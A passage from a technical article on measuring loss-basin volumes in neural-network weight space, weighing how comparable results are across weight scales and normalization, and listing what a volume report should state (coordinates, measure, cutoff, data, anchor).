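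The comparison between weight scales is harder to interpret. EleutherAI drew the initial weights from a uniform distribution but measured the volumes under a Gaussian, and does not report whether the Gaussian's width changed with the weight scale. If it did, each scale had its own measure; otherwise, the networks with the largest weights may have been far out in the Gaussian's tail.

Plain and normalized networks are hardest to compare in weight space, because normalization adds directions in which the function doesn't change. Function probability avoids this problem if both networks use the same inputs, outputs and tolerance. With a matching prior, weight normalization leaves every function's probability unchanged, so any difference in generalization must come from training.

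### What to report with a volume

Two published volumes are comparable only if readers can check that the choices behind them match. A report of a volume should therefore state:

- The coordinates, including whether the network has normalization layers and whether the sampler scales its steps by the size of the weights.
- The measure and its scale, such as the standard deviation of a Gaussian.
- The cutoff, with its value and whether it applies to the loss or to the KL divergence.
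- The data that define the loss or the KL divergence, including how many examples there are and whether the network trained on them.
- The anchor, meaning which trained weights or checkpoint the region surrounds, and whether the volume covers the whole region or only the star domain.
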